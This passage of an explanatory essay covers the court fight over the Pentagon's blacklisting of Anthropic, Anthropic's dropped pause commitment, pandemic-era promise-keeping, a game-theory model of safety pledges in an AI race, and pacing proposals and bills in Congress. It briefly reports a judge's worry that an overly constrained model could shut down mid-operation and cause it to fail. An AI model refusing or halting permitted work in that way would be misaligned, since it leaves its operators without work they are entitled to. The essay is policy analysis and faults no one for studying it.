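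The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military supplies during a war. (The United States had begun bombing Iran hours after the February deadline.)

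On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 act required no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. The company's lack of access to a deployed model did little to help its case, because the military would need updates. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. The majority rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

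Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that even the broader act required deliberate and deceptive interference, and that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings differ partly because they concern different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin's explanation fits the angry public statements and the speed of the decision. The majority's explanation fits the fact that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years but suffered no penalty until it turned down the clause. The majority's view is more worrying for other developers, because if the refusal itself is the security risk,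 a company can't protect itself by refusing quietly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open that month, and unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors supply.

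### Why Anthropic kept one commitment and dropped another

On 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the old promise to pause. The company was giving up a commitment that nobody had yet forced it to act on, while refusing to change another under a direct threat. Hegseth's demand is unlikely to explain why Anthropic dropped the promise, because he wanted different contract terms, which the promise did not affect.

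Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pause, that stopping alone achieves little, doesn't explain the difference either, because it also applies to refusing a customer. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers were available, and OpenAI announced its agreement almost immediately, so by that reasoning Anthropic should have signed.

Anthropic may have seen the two commitments as different in kind. A pause is meant to reduce a danger to the whole world, so it makes sense to ask whether it would work. The limits on use concerned what Anthropic's own product would do, and a company can decline to take part in something even if others will. Anthropic used similar language in court, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". But it also gave practical reasons, such as Claude's unreliability, and companies usually describe their decisions in terms of values.

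A simpler explanation is that a long pause would have cost Anthropic more than refusing the Pentagon. Refusal put one group of customers at risk, along with contractors who might leave to keep their own military work. A long pause would have affected the whole business, and Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading developers. But the supply-chain threat was immediate and could have cost billions, while a pause might never have been required. Anthropic accepted the immediate loss and avoided the more distant one, which suggests that it either thought a pause would be far more expensive or expected Hegseth to back down.

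The form of the two commitments probably mattered as well. Anthropic could drop the pause promise by rewriting its own policy at a time of its choosing, but signing the Pentagon's clause would have meant giving way to an ultimatum in a single public act, which staff and customers would have found much harder to overlook. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, so the refusal also won it some goodwill in the industry it recruits from.

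These explanations are compatible, and one company's behaviour in one week can't distinguish between them. The months since September are a harder test of the cost explanation. In February Anthropic could hope that a court would quickly undo the damage, and for a while one did. It has now lost its challenge to the second designation and, as of its October petition, was still fighting in court instead of accepting the clause.

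## How far the pandemic record applies to AI commitments

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic resembled the pandemic cases, because a government wanted to use a system in ways that an earlier agreement ruled out. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause is harder to compare with those cases, because no health ministry in 2020 had to worry that a rival ministry would overtake it if it kept its word. The pandemic may therefore be a good guide to only some AI pledges. Researchers have drawn lessons for AI from the pandemic since its first months, but mostly about how institutions respond to danger rather than whether they keep promises.

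### Two arguments from 2020

In June 2020 Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, called for ethical review that could keep pace with an emergency. They accepted that AI tools might save lives and that people would need them quickly. CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), a summary from their research centre at Cambridge, lists three minimum requirements: a fast way to anticipate risks, a process for making sure systems behave as intended, and continuing independent oversight. According to Heaven's *If AI is going to help us in a crisis* (2020), Whittlestone also wanted technical experts involved at every level of development.

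They expected these steps to speed up deployment by strengthening public trust. The pandemic apps gave that claim only modest support, since Singapore reached its highest enrolment after its privacy promise failed. The pandemic record gives stronger support to the demand for independent oversight. Norway's data protection regulator and Israel's Supreme Court each stopped or narrowed a system that the officials in charge wanted to keep.

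Other Cambridge researchers gave a related warning as the pandemic went on. The university quotes one of them saying that relaxed ethical requirements could do harm "well beyond the life of the pandemic". The English health service still uses software it adopted for the emergency, so the effects of a hurried choice can last, whether or not they are harmful.

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, was more pessimistic in 2020. She doubted that gradual progress in AI would be much safer than a sudden leap unless institutions improved first. Some in her field hoped that if AI became dangerous gradually, societies would have time to respond, but she pointed out that governments had had some time with COVID-19 and had wasted it. They had failed to apply the lessons of the earlier SARS outbreak, and many let February pass without building up protective equipment or testing capacity.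 In March some commentators were still calling the virus no worse than flu.

Critics objected that COVID-19 caused new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the underlying causes of dangerous behaviour in AI would stay much the same as systems grew stronger. Others somewhat weakened this objection by replying that governments had failed at familiar problems too. Critics also argued that most institutions took about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough for AI, where they could have years. They added that developers can decline to build a dangerous system, whereas nobody can rule out a new virus.

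The point about time looks weaker in 2026, because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. But people inside the industry, at least, have recognized the danger earlier than Krakovna feared. The objection about prevention matters most for judging commitments. If developers can choose not to build something, a promise not to build it could prevent the danger altogether, which no pandemic promise about data could do.

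### Writing the rules before the crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the British policy institute Chatham House, share Krakovna's pessimism about foresight. They think binding international coordination on AI is almost impossible at present. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home.

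In their view, a serious AI crisis might change this, just as the Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety norms and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. They want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties that states could adopt quickly and agreeing which risks are unacceptable. They would give national AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, under predefined conditions. Engineers would also need working tools for shutting a model down. Their case studies suggest that this kind of reform works best when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place. They cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

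The pandemic's privacy record supports the advice to prepare. Australia's federal government wrote its limits before launching COVIDSafe, whereas Singapore and Western Australia waited until police had asked for data. But governments also use powers prepared in advance, as England's health secretary did with medical records. A treaty drafted for an AI crisis would therefore need to limit emergency powers as well as create them. Wilkinson and colleagues do ask for democratic accountability, and they concede that crises have not reliably produced good governance.

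Events since March fit their argument to a small extent. After a summer of incidents involving AI agents, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting them, though a hotline falls far short of an enforceable limit. Amodei welcomed the move in November.

### A model of promises in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models when a developer in a race would keep a promise to be careful. In the model, each of two developers either takes safety precautions throughout or skips them. Precautions cost money in every round and slow the developer down. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they tie. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

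In the paper's main example, the market is worth 4 per round and the developers divide it in proportion to their speed. A careful developer pays 1 per round for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a careless one skips them and moves at 1.5. The prize is 10,000 and takes a careful developer 100 rounds to reach, so it is worth 100 per round to a sole winner at that speed. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

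- If both are careful, each gets half the prize and half the market, minus the cost: 50 + 2 − 1 = 51 per round.
- If both are careless, they finish sooner, but disaster halves the expected gain: 0.5 × (75 + 2) = 38.5 each.
- If only one is careless, it can expect 0.5 × (150 + 2.4) = 76.2, while its careful rival gets 1.6 − 1 = 0.6.

Each developer earns more by skipping precautions, whether the other is careful (76.2 against 51) or not (38.5 against 0.6). Yet when both skip them, both earn less than if both had been careful. With these speeds, this conflict between individual and joint interest arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Both developers gain by racing if the chance is lower, while carefulness tends to spread without enforcement if it is higher, because developers in the model copy whichever strategy earns more.

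Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both join, and a developer that breaks it loses speed. A penalty of 1 cuts the cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, below the careful developer's 1, so cheating no longer wins the race. The penalty can come from an outside institution or from the other developer, which then slows down as well. If punishing slows the careful developer by 0.3, it still moves at 0.7 and stays ahead. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops moving, and some developers benefit from cheating.

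The word "voluntary" in the paper's title applies only to joining. A developer can refuse to join without penalty, but once it joins, it cannot leave or rewrite the terms. AI companies' safety frameworks are much more voluntary, because a company can change its promises whenever it likes. The model therefore supports binding agreements between rivals, but it gives little reason to trust a policy that one company writes for itself.

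The model also leaves out harm to anyone except the developer that caused the disaster. If the chance of disaster were 20 percent, two careless developers could each expect 0.8 × 77 = 61.6, more than the 51 they would get by being careful, so racing counts in the model as the better outcome for everyone. People outside the two companies who might be hurt would probably disagree. The model assumes, too, that developers can see when a rival has cheated. Han and colleagues say that adding more developers would not change the general lessons, but more companies would mean more conduct to check.

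AI developers have been compared with vaccine developers, who also raced for a large prize and might have been tempted to cut corners. But a vaccine maker can earn the prize only after a regulator has accepted its evidence of safety, whereas an AI developer can in most cases release its product and start earning. On this view, the important difference between the two races is who controls access to the market.

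### An emergency without an end

Governments declared their COVID-19 emergencies over, which ended some of the emergency measures. The AI race has no comparable event. Amodei describes the present as "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", which implies that the danger will ease later, but he does not say how anyone could recognise when it has.

An end date would also have a different effect in AI. Most of the pandemic's sunset clauses applied to a government's power over people, so expiry protected the public. If a company's AI safeguards expired, the public would lose protection, as users of India's Aarogya Setu did when the rules on their data lapsed while the app was still running.

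It would make more sense to put an expiry date on the exceptions. A developer that loosened its safeguards because of a rival's conduct could be required to restore them after, say, 90 days unless it publicly justified the exception again. Israel's phone-tracking law worked roughly like this, but the government kept renewing its declarations. An expiry date would therefore help only if someone other than the developer decided on renewal.

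### What a later law can repair

Most pandemic promises concerned the use of data, and a government can delete data or forbid its use after a promise has failed. Western Australia's law could not undo the earlier disclosures to police, but it protected everyone else in the database.

A developer can delete a model too, but its staff will remember how they built it, and competitors will know that it can be built. If someone has stolen or published the model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies. It is therefore much riskier to wait until a promise is broken and then legislate when the promise is about what to build. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the pandemic is a full guide to AI, because several of the pandemic's better outcomes came from fixing problems after they occurred.

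The pandemic record applies better to AI pledges about use. Anthropic's ban on the mass surveillance of Americans was a form of purpose limitation, and it came under much the same kind of pressure as the promises about check-in data. The technical limits carry over less well. Exposure notification protected people because no authority collected the record that police might have wanted. The nearest equivalent for AI is declining to build a dangerous capability, which competition makes difficult.

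### Who decides that an exception applies

When a developer's policy lets it relax its safeguards because of a rival's conduct, the developer itself decides whether that conduct qualifies. Governments often judged their own emergencies during the pandemic too, but Israelis who objected to phone tracking could go to a court that had the power to stop the tracking. Someone who thinks an AI company has misjudged a competitor has no similar recourse unless a law or contract provides it.

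Evidence about AI commitments is also harder to obtain. A court can demand infection figures from a health ministry, but competing AI companies have commercial reasons to withhold information about their safeguards.

The public also has less leverage over AI companies than it had over pandemic apps. People could refuse to install the apps where they were voluntary, but nobody can opt out of the risk from a model that someone else builds. Staff and customers have some influence. By Amodei's own account, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This method gives people outside the industry no way to object.

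### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

These differences suggest four questions to ask of any proposal to slow AI development: what event triggers the limit, who outside the company judges whether that event has occurred, what happens to a company that ignores the limit, and when does the limit end?

In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

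No signatory promises to do anything specific, so the letter is not a commitment, but it is still useful evidence. The signatories say that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem Han and colleagues describe, and they want the means to solve it together.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI. In a November essay, he turned this into principles for legislation. The passages that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* answer most of the four questions. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee. The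 government could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Amodei also proposes that companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. In the meantime, Anthropic will try its own 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

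Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run, which Amodei called "very substantial", would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the postponement. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but they show that a company can make a large sacrifice in a close race and still gain the public little time. Lifland favours a much longer slowdown under an international agreement.

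In June, Anthropic proposed fines that would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). In November, Amodei added that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about liability but considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

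Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched its leader's essays. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. A company that helps write its own regulation is tempted, like the states Downs and colleagues studied, to choose rules that are easy to keep.

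### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's alternative in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

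*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, a week earlier, Pachocki had suggested measuring this with perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A lower score means a more capable model. OpenAI calculates it on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the logarithm of the score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

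A numeric trigger like this one is clearer than "unacceptable risk", but each company would test its models on its own code, so the scores would not be comparable. The measure also covers only the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same score, although Anthropic's own index of capability rates them 127 and 142.5. If developers capped only the first stage, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

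The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, so each company would report its own score and nobody could penalise a false one. In Han and colleagues' model, cheating stops being advantageous only because somebody detects and punishes it.

| Proposal | Trigger | Outside judge | Penalty | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None | None | None | None |
| Amodei's plan | A significantly more capable model, or an unacceptable risk | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Blocked training or release, and liability for carelessness | 60 to 90 days for the waiting period, which an agency could extend |
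| OpenAI's limits | A perplexity score | None named | Nobody to impose one | Each limit lasts until safeguards are ready |

### The bills before Congress

A law could provide the outside judge that the companies' own promises lack. In September a coalition of campaign groups told Senate leaders in a letter that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. The letter, published by ARI (2026), called recent voluntary transparency agreements progress but said they go only as far as the companies allow.

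By early December members of Congress had put forward three main bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Under each bill, therefore, someone outside the company would judge its models, and a bad result would have consequences for the company. The bills differ more in what triggers the process.

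Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the simplest trigger, because a developer would need approval before releasing any advanced model. Developers would then be in roughly the same position as Han and colleagues' vaccine makers, who cannot collect the prize until a regulator is satisfied. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would be harder for a later administration to abandon than a practice. But approval at release comes too late for dangers that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally.

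The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, covers more of that period. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, whom Han and colleagues' model leaves out. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and Anthropic says it has already met its own threshold for automated AI research.

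Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have more discretion and companies less certainty about what counts as a breach. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which required independent audits and incident reports and aimed to replace differing state rules with national ones.

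An earlier draft did include an end date, but it was for overriding state AI laws, which the draft would have done for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such an end date protects the public if the federal rules turn out to be weak, because states regain their powers without needing a vote in Congress. The three current bills avoid the problem by leaving stronger state laws in place. Congress could still add fines or a review date to any of them.

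The Democrats take control of both houses in January and could pass such a bill, but they may get a cool response from the White House (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Meanwhile, without a new statute, the administration's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.
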